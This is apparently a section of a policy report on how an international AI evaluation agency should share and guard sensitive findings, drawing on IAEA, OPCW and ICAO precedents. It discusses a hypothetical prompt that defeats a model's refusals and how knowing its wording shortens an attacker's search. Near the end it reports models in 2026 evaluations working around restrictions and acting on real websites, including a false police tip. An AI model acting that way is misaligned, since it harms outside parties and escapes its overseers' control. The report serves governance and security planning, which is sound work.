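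Having the full text didn't lead the US and Britain to the right answer. They invaded in March 2003, and their search teams found no stockpiles. The missing pages would probably not have helped the elected members either, since the inspectors' main doubts concerned records that Iraq had failed to produce. But these members were judging a possible case for war, and had to trust that the cuts didn't matter.

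### Libya's sealed drawings

In December 2003 Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme and handed the IAEA documents on how to design and build a bomb. By late January the documents were under seal in Washington, and American experts were to open them with UN officials present, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004). The IAEA, the US and Britain had argued over who would run Libya's disarmament, but agreed that month that the agency would verify the programme and the two governments would remove it.

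Other members had little basis for demanding the weapon drawings. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA's inspectors help to enforce, forbids the nuclear powers from helping anyone else build a bomb. The treaty allows only some states to have nuclear weapons, so unequal access to a weapon design followed from a rule these members had accepted.

The Board received conclusions instead of the documents. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reported that Libya lacked the means to make weapon components and that inspectors had found no sign of it trying. The documents were still outside Libya under the agency's seal almost five years after Libya had produced them.

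But the seal protected only one copy. Inspectors found that the smuggling network that had supplied Libya kept much of its sensitive information electronically, including some on weapon design. Some of the network's papers were more up to date than a related one found in Iran. The agency told its Board that these files existed, but not what was in them. A prompt that defeats Alder 4's refusals is in some ways harder to contain than the drawings, because another specialist might discover it independently a week later. Secrecy would give Alder time to repair the model, but nobody could say how much.

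### The nerve agent in Salisbury

After the poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical. The OPCW's two-page public *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirms Britain's identification and describes the chemical as very pure, but does not name it. The name and structure are in a classified report that every member state could read.

Britain chose this arrangement, asking the OPCW to publish the summary and send the full report to all members, including Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack (UK government, *Salisbury incident*). In *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, Britain's representative, Wilson (2018), told the other delegations that they had received the same report as Britain, "without any redaction or amendment". Syria also received it, although UN and OPCW investigators had held its government responsible for a sarin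 attack the year before. When two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury that summer, the OPCW (2018) again named the chemical only in a report for members.

Treating members equally did little harm in this case, because a Russian chemist had published structures for this family of nerve agents in a book ten years earlier. In 2019 the members added such agents to the treaty's public list of controlled chemicals. They had little choice, because a company cannot declare a chemical without knowing what it is. A ban on a dangerous kind of AI training would raise the same problem, since developers would have to know what the ban covered in order to obey it.

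The OPCW withholds its laboratories' full reports even from member states to hide which laboratories did the work, according to a statement quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, exploited this secrecy when he claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ. Other governments couldn't check the laboratory's report, so they had to trust the OPCW's explanation.

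Russia rejected the findings anyway. Its embassy in London had said it would accept the results only if Russian experts took part. But Russia had a copy of the evidence, so it was in a poor position to complain that Britain was hiding it.

### How ICAO reports a badly guarded airport

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits airport security in its member states. It publishes the results of its safety audits but keeps its security audits confidential, because a published gap could help someone plan an attack. Only the audited state receives the full security report.

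For years other governments received almost nothing. In 2007 ICAO's assembly of members asked its governing council to consider telling states about unresolved problems. As a result, all members can now see two charts for each audited state on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. One chart shows how well the state supervises its airports, and the other shows how well it complies with the international standards.

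Since 2010 there has also been a faster procedure for a serious gap, such as passengers boarding without proper screening:

1. The auditors tell the state about the problem while they are still there.
2. A committee at ICAO checks that the concern is justified.
3. If it is, the state receives the details in writing within 15 days of the auditors' closing briefing.
4. The state gets at most another 15 days to deal with it.
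5. If it fails, ICAO tells all members that the state has an unresolved concern, but not what it is.

This is the most useful of the four precedents for an AI agency. The only government that can fix the problem gets the full details, and the threat of a warning to all the others gives it a reason to act quickly. States are also treated equally, because each sees everything about itself and the same limited information about the others. The drawback is that a government whose citizens fly to the airport learns that there is a problem, but not whether it concerns luggage or catering.

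### Equal members and unequal needs

Governments have practical reasons to insist on equal access. They pay for the agency and have to enforce its verdicts, and a minister who can't see the evidence will find it hard to ban a popular product. But most governments have no use for the prompt that defeated Alder 4, and giving it to them would only increase the risk of a leak.

Restrictions on who may read a document also tend to loosen. ICAO loosened its restrictions after 2007. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015) notes that the IAEA once kept some Board papers from members outside the Board and later gave them more access. An AI agency that sends a document to five governments should therefore expect others to ask for it. Leaving the dangerous details out of the document would be safer than relying on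 a short distribution list.

The rule that the Council used for Iraq would also work badly for AI. Five states already knew how to build nuclear weapons, so they were the obvious group to receive the details. The US and China have the most expertise in frontier models, but each would be reading about the other's companies. For a finding about viruses, many countries have good specialists, and no country is supposed to have biological weapons.

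### What an attacker or a rival learns from a result

A result can do harm even if it contains no instructions. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked results can steer hostile or competing groups towards ideas they had not thought promising. Someone who assumes that AI models are useless for growing viruses may not bother to try. An official finding that Alder 4 helps novices would correct that assumption and might give them a reason to steal access.

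Naming the model also saves an attacker work. If ten models are on sale and only one will give the help, an attacker who tries them in random order will need to try 5.5 on average to find it. An attacker who knows the name needs to try only one, which is about four-fifths fewer. The methods behind a result can be even more dangerous than the name, because evaluators look for ways to bring out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress, and these may work on other models.

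A result gives competitors useful market information. Suppose Alder 4 scores 70 on a test of laboratory planning, and no model on sale scores above 40. Weeks before the launch, rivals would learn that Alder had found something new. They could then put more money into their own experiments in that area. Investors could also trade on what they learn. If a diplomat hears that the agency will hold up the release, somebody can sell shares in Alder the next day.

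Thurnherr adds that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, since work that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable too. An agency therefore can't assume a document is harmless just because its authors work on safety.

### What AI institutes share with one another

The European Union and nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) have the beginnings of a system for sharing such results. Their institutes formed a network in 2024 and agreed to share results from domestic tests "as appropriate". Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, tried to work out what "as appropriate" should mean for the British and American institutes, which have the best access to frontier companies.

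Under her method, the institutes ask whether the information includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could make models more capable or endanger national security. If both answers are no, they should share the information. If either answer is a clear yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a close ally. They should decide all other cases individually.

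| Thurnherr's tier | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for testing and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished safety research; forecasts and risk estimates; detailed test methods; results of tests after release; results of tests before release, once the model is out |
| Keep back for now | Results of tests before release, while the model is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; weights, datasets and training secrets; detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies |

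Almost everything the network shows in public comes from the top row. It met in Seoul in July 2026 under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members showed one another testing tools, discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents and completed a first guide to good practice, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They haven't said whether they also exchange results on unreleased models. The British and American institutes did test two unreleased models together in late 2024, which fits Thurnherr's exception for close allies.

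The proposal reflects the point of view of the two best-informed institutes. Kenya's institute would probably draw up a different table. Thurnherr also writes that the categories are too broad, and the treatment of test results shows why. The results move from the bottom row to the middle one on the day the model goes on sale, because the company then has less to lose. But unless Alder has repaired the model by then, the release increases the danger to the public, because every customer can use the prompt that defeats Alder 4, which hardly anyone could use before.

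### The draft treaty and the Paris Call

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop development of AI far more capable than people. A technical body would check compliance, under a council whose only members at first would be the US and China.

Under Article XIII, this body would test new models itself. Other governments might learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they would get no access to a model they had not trained unless its owner agreed. The head of the body could release details to governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. No state could veto the release, so the clause would allow faster disclosure than anything at the IAEA or the OPCW. But the clause is very narrow. It would not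 cover a warning about a flaw in water utilities' software that could kill many people without threatening the species.

Article X sets a different rule for the two leading powers. The body must give them, unfiltered, everything it receives or produces that is relevant to compliance. Scher and colleagues expect both the United States and China to insist on checking compliance for themselves, and they are probably right. But each country's officials could then read the files on the other's models. The rule could also expose informants. The same article includes a promise to protect whistleblowers' identities, yet if a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre, the body would have to pass the report to Beijing unfiltered. The draft does not specify which rule prevails.

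A real agreement came a year later, on 9 November 2026, at a meeting in Paris hosted by President Macron. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration with no legal force. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, whereas Stanciuc (2026) counted six governments and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and omit the US, China, Google and Meta.

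The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public collection of testing materials. They did not define "non-sensitive" or name anyone to decide what it covers. The collection could include protocols for *red-teaming* (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If those protocols are detailed, the signatories would be publishing material that Thurnherr hesitated to share even within a network of ten friendly members.

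The wording on warnings is more cautious. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of harm. They will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Alder could sign the text and still tell nobody about the virus result until its lawyers were satisfied.

The draft treaty would send all the details of a dangerous finding to two governments, and the Paris Call promises the harmless part to everyone. Most of the people who could do something about Alder 4 need more detail than the public would get, but less than the two governments would.

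### One finding at four levels of detail

Suppose the agency has just confirmed that the version of Alder 4 meant for sale can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It could describe the finding in four ways:

| Level | What it would say | Who could act on it | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | An unreleased model poses a serious biological danger | Governments could review their emergency plans; other developers could recheck their own models | Confirmation that some model can help |
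| Verdict | Alder 4 gives novices substantial help with viruses and must stay off the market until a repair passes a second test | Alder's government and foreign regulators could block the sale | The name of the model to steal or get an account for |
| Method summary | How the trial worked, how much the model improved the volunteers' plans, what type of wording defeated the refusals and what kind of repair worked | Other developers and institutes could look for the same weakness; scientists could judge the evidence | A shorter search for wording that works, perhaps on several models |
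| Full record | The exact prompt, the answers, the volunteers' plans and the marking guide | Alder could repair the model; a few specialists could check the marking | Instructions that work without the model |

An alert can go to every member state within a day. Its main weakness is that its timing can reveal the developer, because anyone who knows that the agency is testing Alder's model can guess that the alert is about Alder. To make this harder, the agency could keep its test schedule confidential and send a message every Monday, even though most would report nothing. It should also follow ICAO's example and have a second group confirm a finding before sending an alert. AI tests are so unreliable that unconfirmed alerts would often be wrong, and governments would stop reading them.

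The verdict has to reach the governments that can block a sale. For an unreleased model, these are Alder's own government and the regulators of its main markets. The other members can wait a few weeks, since their citizens can't use the model yet. ICAO's 15-day deadline would fit here. If Alder hadn't repaired the model by then, all members would receive the verdict. Once the repaired model has passed its test, the agency can publish the verdict, because the model customers can buy no longer gives the dangerous help.

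If the model is already on sale, the agency should shorten the deadline to days. If Alder has published the weights, waiting serves no purpose because nobody can recall the copies. For the same reason, a public verdict would permanently draw attention to a dangerous tool, so the agency might do better to send the verdict confidentially to health and security services and publish nothing for some time.

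The hardest decision is who should receive the method summary. Alder's competitors need it most, because the same type of wording may also work against their models, but it would help an attacker a good deal too. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds for someone who doesn't know the type of wording, and one in 50 for someone who does. By the formula for missed answers, knowing it cuts the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from about 3,000 to about 150. The agency could therefore send the summary first to the national institutes and, with Alder's name removed, to the safety teams of companies whose models might have the weakness. It could then send all members a version that leaves out the type of wording.

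Nobody outside the evaluation needs the full record. Alder's engineers need the prompt, but not the marking guide. A biologist checking whether an answer would really work needs the answer, but not the prompt or the company's name. Neither has any use for the volunteers' personal details. If the record is split this way, one careless or dishonest reader can't leak all of it.

The flaw in the water utilities' software needs a separate distribution list. The software's maker needs the full description to write a fix. The utilities mainly need to know what to disconnect in the meantime, and national cybersecurity agencies can tell them without explaining why. But even an instruction to switch off remote access suggests where the flaw is. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they publish, but utilities can take much longer to install an update.

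### The case for telling more people

People who favour wide disclosure argue, first, that defenders need warning. Experience in computer security supports this argument. A software maker that knows a flaw will be published has a strong reason to write a fix, and thousands of users can then install it within days. Whether the same holds for other dangers depends on whether defenders can act faster than attackers. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly and still took almost a year, but if the agency published a method for growing a virus, an attacker could start using it as soon as they had read it.

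Some defenders against biological attacks need details, however. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. If Alder 4 suggested a way around the screening, those companies would need to know which orders to look for. The agency could send them the sequences without the model's explanation of how to use them. A few dozen companies could act on this information immediately, while a general warning to 190 governments would mostly lead to discussion.

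The other argument, that nobody can check a secret verdict, is harder to answer. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for outside evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. They also want companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another. The letter is about evaluators working inside AI companies, which could otherwise suppress bad results. An international agency would face similar pressure from governments, since a state with a large AI industry might want its own company to pass and its competitors to fail.

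The agency could provide most of that openness while keeping the dangerous parts secret. It could publish how long it tested Alder 4, which kinds of access it had, how many volunteers took part, how large the improvement was and how many of the six evaluators agreed. Readers could then see whether the trial was too small to support the verdict. But they couldn't check whether the specialists had marked the volunteers' plans correctly without reading the plans.

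Someone independent would have to read them instead, and a leak becomes much more likely as the number of readers grows. Suppose each reader has one chance in 1,000 of leaking a document in a given year. With five readers, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 0.5%. With 1,000 readers, the number that Iran says can open the IAEA's confidential reports, the chance is 63%.

The five specialists could come from the five regions that the OPCW uses to fill its Confidentiality Commission, with each region's governments choosing one. They would read the plans on the agency's premises, leave their notes there and publish only whether they agreed with the marking. This would meet Syria's 2002 demand that no government see more than another. Syria might still have objected, because a specialist from a neighbouring country could have known what was in the missing pages when Syria's ambassador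 did not.

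## Which leak risks do classifications of international institutions leave out?

How well rules about who may read a finding work depends on the agency that applies them. Most proposals for international AI bodies start with the job the body would do and leave its staff, legal position and computers for later. Two surveys published in 2023 take this approach. Both are functional typologies, which classify possible international institutions by the job each would do.

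### What the 2023 surveys say about secrets

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible institutions and discuss security for three of them:

| Institution | Job | Remarks on secrets and security |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on AI's opportunities and risks | Nothing about guarding secrets |
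| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Inspections could reveal state secrets to adversaries; security rules and automated monitoring might reduce the risk |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Dangerous technology could spread; the body should restrict the movement of weights and may have to exclude some states |
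| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | Researchers might copy the weights, imitate a model from its answers or learn how to rebuild it |

The AI Safety Project receives the most detailed discussion. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting its membership, dividing up information, limiting how researchers use each model and setting up internal reviews. They add that researchers can red-team a model through an interface. Research on a model's internals requires the weights, but perhaps not those of the latest model.

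The paper's summary table lists three main challenges for the Governance Organization, the body that might inspect companies: getting states to join, keeping up with changing risks and limiting its own scope. The table omits secrecy, although the text discusses it. The paper also recommends that the Safety Project publish its safety-relevant insights. These would include the prompt that defeated Alder 4's refusals, which would help attackers if published.

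Maas and Villalobos (2023) review 49 proposals for new AI bodies in *International AI Institutions* and sort them into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. Their remarks on security are short and mostly report other people's views. Robert Trager and others propose that each state set up its own regulator and that an international body certify the states, which they think would spread fewer industry secrets than IAEA-style monitoring. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objects that central control of frontier AI would favour malicious actors who are willing to steal models. Maas and Villalobos also repeat Ho and colleagues' security measures, warn that joint research could lead to "model leaking", and note that sharing a technology can spread its dangers.

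Maas and Villalobos list five questions that founders would have to settle, including the voting rules and whether one body should do several jobs. None of the five concerns secrecy, staff or liability. They conclude that most proposals are vague about the specific attributes an institution would need.

### Why an agency's job is a poor guide to its leaks

Both surveys treat checking compliance as a single job, but there are very different ways to do it. Alder's national institute could test Alder 4 on Alder's premises and send the agency a verdict, or the agency could send six evaluators from five countries and take a copy of the weights back to its headquarters. The second arrangement adds foreign staff, another legal system and another copy of the weights. Conversely, a research project and an inspectorate do different jobs, but if both store weights, they will attract the same thieves.

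The risk of a leak therefore depends heavily on who employs the evaluators, whose law binds them and where the secrets are kept. Trager's proposal changes all three but leaves the institution's job much the same. Maas and Villalobos report this advantage, but their classification has no category for it. The job still matters, since a body that only writes scientific reports needs few secrets, and the 2023 surveys were mainly meant to establish which jobs states might want done.

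Later work by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, addresses leak risks more directly. They compare joint work on verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, asking whether each would advance AI everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose other sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judge verification methods and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may learn how its security works, and a rival who helps design the checking equipment could build in a hidden way to cheat.

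This is the best correction among the later classifications, because a project can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. But it concerns research shared between rival states, so it isn't designed to show what happens when an inspector changes jobs or a company wants compensation. Thurnherr, who contributed to it, sorts information by sensitivity in her own proposal but doesn't say how an agency should hire staff or store files.

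Other schemes are still organised mainly around functions or membership. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides the field into seven building blocks, such as red lines and emergency response, and asks for "secure and privacy-preserving" ways to check compliance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) matches problems to functions and precedents, with the IAEA as a precedent for monitoring frontier models. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body China proposed, classifies institutions by whom they admit and scores how formal they are. An institution earns a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, so it could get full marks for formality without any rule on secrets.

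Studies of individual agreements do discuss the risk of leaks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, concludes that balancing transparency with legitimate secrets "can be challenging". Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verifying their proposed ban. Several sources of leaks still need closer study.

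### When showing a file counts as an export

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is called a *deemed export*. Letting someone read source code on a screen can be enough. If Alder were American and its code were controlled, it might need licences for several of the six evaluators even though the code never left the building. Licences would probably be easier to get for citizens of allied countries, so the agency could end up with a team that the other members didn't trust.

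National law can also compel people and companies to disclose the agency's secrets. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese authorities could demand that an evaluator who returned to China break their promise of secrecy to the agency. American authorities can order American cloud companies to hand over customers' data, even data stored abroad. The agency's immunity might give it grounds to resist such an order, but only if it found out in time.

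Nuclear secrecy is stricter because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If Alder 4 wrote a correct passage about warhead design, the transcript might be secret before anyone had read it. Marking the passage "correct" could reveal a further secret, because an evaluator without clearance would learn which of the model's guesses was right. The law's reach is uncertain. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

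The agency could have specialists with clearance in a state that has nuclear weapons test an AI model on nuclear questions and report only their verdict. Other members would then have to trust, for example, the American government's opinion of an American company's model. Specialists from two nuclear states could reduce that problem by testing the model separately, with their own questions, and comparing verdicts.

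On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls that would create similar difficulties for tests of Chinese models. The controls cover 23 AI technologies and would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. China would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the Chinese state-affiliated outlet Global Times.

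The period for public comment ended on 15 November, but a registration requirement applied immediately, even to exports already under way, according to a consultant cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). An agency outside China could therefore probably query a Chinese model from its own offices. It would need a licence to take a copy of a restricted model, and there might be no licence available for a banned one.

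This line suits a government that wants to prevent copying, but it does less to protect the public, because a helpful-only version is dangerous even if people can use it only through an interface. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover an unreleased version.

The agency's founding treaty could state that disclosing information to approved evaluators for an agreed test is not an export. It could also give each government 30 days to approve or reject a proposed evaluator. The US and China would then have to change their own laws, which neither is likely to do quickly. Until then, the agency could write the tests and let local staff with clearance run them, perhaps in an enclave.

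### Nobody to sue

Suppose Alder's training recipe turns up at a competitor a year after the evaluation. The agency would probably have immunity, like the OPCW, whose treaty protects it from liability for leaks. Alder could sue the competitor, but it would have to show where the recipe came from. The best evidence would be the agency's record of who opened the file. Courts usually can't demand an international organisation's records either, so immunity could protect the thief as well as the agency.

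An international institution can promise to settle claims and still refuse to consider them. A 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims against it. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity.

Space law has a better arrangement. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, an international organisation that accepts the convention can owe compensation for damage its satellite causes. If it hasn't paid an agreed sum within six months, the claimant state can demand the money from the organisation's members. An AI treaty could copy this rule and let companies claim directly. A claims panel would need the right to read the access logs, and could presume the agency was at fault if they were missing.

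Governments would want a limit on what they might owe. With 50 members and a limit of $500 million per leak, equal shares would come to $10 million each. That might be far less than the recipe was worth, but it would give every member a reason to care about the agency's security. Money would help little if a dangerous method leaked, because the people at risk couldn't all be identified, let alone compensated in advance.

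### Where evaluators work next

International organisations often limit how long staff can serve. At the OPCW, the limit for most staff is seven years. Such limits bring in fresh expertise and make it harder for one country's officials to hold a post permanently, but they increase the number of people who have seen secrets. If an agency employed 60 evaluators and each stayed for seven years, eight or nine would leave every year. After ten years, about 86 former evaluators would be working elsewhere, compared with 60 at the agency.

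*AI Security Priorities* describes insiders as among the most significant risks for the theft of model weights and other secrets, and cites advice from RAND, an American research institute, to reduce the number of people with access. It also describes most technology companies' background checks as insufficient. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, for China's benefit. An evaluator who remembers which of Alder's experiments failed would leave no copied files as evidence.

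The agency probably couldn't screen people much better than the companies do. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have admitted that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The paper recommends that developers send regulators detailed descriptions of their defences in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. If the agency received such descriptions, an evaluator who left for a hostile government could tell that government how to attack several companies.

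Moves to ministries need as much attention as moves to competitors. An official lent to the agency for two years may return to an office that buys AI for the army or decides on export licences. Without being asked for a secret, the official might advise against buying Alder 4 because of something they learned at the agency, and give a harmless reason. UNSCOM showed that experts on loan can gather intelligence for the governments that lend them, but even an honest official can't forget confidential information.

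A blanket ban on working for AI companies would deter most good applicants. The agency could instead record which secrets each evaluator had seen and restrict only the jobs in which those secrets would be useful. The restriction on Alder's recipe could end after two years. If nine people a year each needed a year's paid leave at $300,000, the leave would cost $2.7 million annually, which is small compared with the value of one training recipe. Governments that lend staff could promise not to ask them about their work, and the agency could stop borrowing staff from any government that broke the promise.

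### What the agency's behaviour reveals

Outsiders can learn about a finding without seeing any document. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious danger that testing would find. Developers of nine-tenths of those models miss their planned release date, and so do developers of 15% of the others, because of bugs or marketing problems. Out of 2,000 models, the delayed ones would be:

100 dangerous models × 90% = 90

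1,900 other models × 15% = 285

When Alder misses its date, an observer can therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a serious finding from 5% to 24%, since 90 of the 375 delayed models have one. Suppose the agency also calls an unscheduled meeting, as it does for 80% of the delayed models with a serious finding and 2% of the other delayed models. It would call such meetings for 72 models with a serious finding and about six without, so the observer could raise the estimate to about 93% without anyone leaking information.

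A spy could also use smaller signs to decide which company to attack. The agency might book flights for three virus specialists, ask Alder for another fortnight of access or hire a laboratory. Each piece of information may be harmless on its own, so a clerk who follows the secrecy rules might publish the travel budget.

Classifications by function treat a warning as the institution's product and rarely cover what else it reveals. Maas and Villalobos and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* both cite the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent. The convention requires a state to report when and where an accident happened. Neighbours need the location to work out where the wind will carry the radiation. An attacker gains little from knowing it, but the location of a dangerous model is much more useful to a thief.

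The agency could make its behaviour less revealing by following a fixed calendar. Alder gave 90 days' notice of its release and had its verdict after ten weeks. If the agency announced every verdict on day 90, an early pass could not make a later one look suspicious, but a typical safe model would wait about 20 days longer. For the same reason, governments could meet every month and the agency could send its alerts every Monday. Some emergencies will require action before the next scheduled date, but the agency would then know that it was revealing something and could warn Alder to tighten its security first.

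### Five companies' secrets in one place

Suppose each of five companies has a 2% chance of losing its secrets in any year. On average, they lose 0.1 sets of secrets a year between them. If an agency holds copies of all five sets and has the same 2% chance of a break-in, it adds:

2% × 5 sets = 0.1 sets a year

The expected number of losses doubles. The chance of having at least one loss in a year rises much less, from 9.6% to 11.4%, assuming the break-ins are independent:

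without the agency: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

with the agency: 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%

Most years would therefore look much the same as before, but the worst case would be far more likely. The agency would raise the chance of all five companies losing their secrets in the same year from about one in 310 million (0.02⁵) to about one in 50 (2%).

The one-in-310-million figure is too optimistic, because companies share some software and one flaw could expose several of them. But the 2% figure for the agency may also be too optimistic, because five companies' secrets in one store would be worth more effort to a thief than any single company's. This supports Howard's objection to central control.

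An agency that kept all five sets would have to reduce its own yearly risk to 0.2%, a tenth of the companies' risk, to add only a tenth to the expected losses. A new organisation with staff from dozens of countries is unlikely to manage that. Holding fewer sets at once would be easier. If the agency tested one company at a time and deleted each set before receiving the next, a break-in would expose one set instead of five, and the agency would add 0.02 sets a year to the expected losses instead of 0.1.

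The agency could also keep each company's files in a separate store with its own keys and administrators. If each store still had a 2% risk, this would not reduce the average number of losses, but it would make it very unlikely that one thief could take everything. A single administrator with access to all five stores would remove that protection.

### When the model under test gets out

A model that can use a computer may leak information itself, though evaluators usually treat the model as something to protect. A test of hacking skills gives it a network to attack. If that network is connected to outside systems, the model may send test files to a stranger's server or attack somebody else's system. Either could reveal that a test is taking place and what the evaluators are looking for.

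Such accidents happened several times in 2026, including the test in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

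Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI went further and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

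An international agency should start with the same restriction. It could give the model a stored copy of the web pages it needs and a realistic but closed network to attack. The test would be somewhat less informative, since a model might notice that the pages never change and behave better than it would outside the test. If a particular test needs a live connection, evaluators could limit it to a short list of addresses whose owners have agreed, and have a person watch the traffic.

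The agency and Alder would also have to agree in advance on who warns the victim. Both might want to keep quiet, Alder to protect its launch and the agency to protect the finding. If the agency had immunity, the owner of the damaged system would have nobody to sue, except perhaps Alder.

### Suppliers and AI tools

An agency buys or borrows much of what it uses. Some of the national authorities the IAEA works with supply it with surveillance cameras and develop software for analysing inspection data. This saves money and lets both sides use the equipment, but an inspected state may understand the inspectors' tools better than the inspectors do. IAEA analysts can also choose satellite images directly from a supplier's online catalogue, and a supplier that records their choices could learn which sites interest them.

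An AI agency would have the same problem with rented computers. Even if the provider never read a file, its billing records would show when a large test started and how long it ran. Recruiters, laboratories and travel agents would know other details of the agency's work. Mercor was a supplier of this kind, and information hacked from it helped intruders find Claude Mythos. The agency could give suppliers project numbers instead of company names, and order extra satellite pictures or computing time to make its real interests less obvious.

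Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. This would work for the program that marks answers, as long as the questions remained secret. It would be less useful for a chip, which outsiders can't easily take apart and compare with its published design.

The agency would want AI to read thousands of transcripts, but the companies that make the best models are the ones it inspects. If it used Alder's model to mark a competitor's answers, Alder might see the competitor's results in its logs. The model might also mark Alder's own products more generously. Running the model offline, as the IAEA does with its chatbot, would prevent the leak but not bias or unreliable behaviour.

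*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that governments should treat AI models with access to secrets much like employees with clearance, and test each model in the setting where it will work to find out whether it would misuse its access. The paper is about American national security, but its advice would suit an international agency whose AI assistant could read all the agency's files. A human evaluator might open 20 files in a day, whereas the assistant could copy every file in minutes, so it should have access only to the files for its current case.

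Before giving the AI assistant real files, the agency could plant a fake training recipe among test files and see whether any of it appeared in answers about another company. It could repeat the test after every update, since updates might change the assistant's behaviour. To check the answers for leaks, it could use two models from competing companies and send their disagreements to a person. Both models might make the same mistake, so the person should also check a random sample of the answers they agree on.
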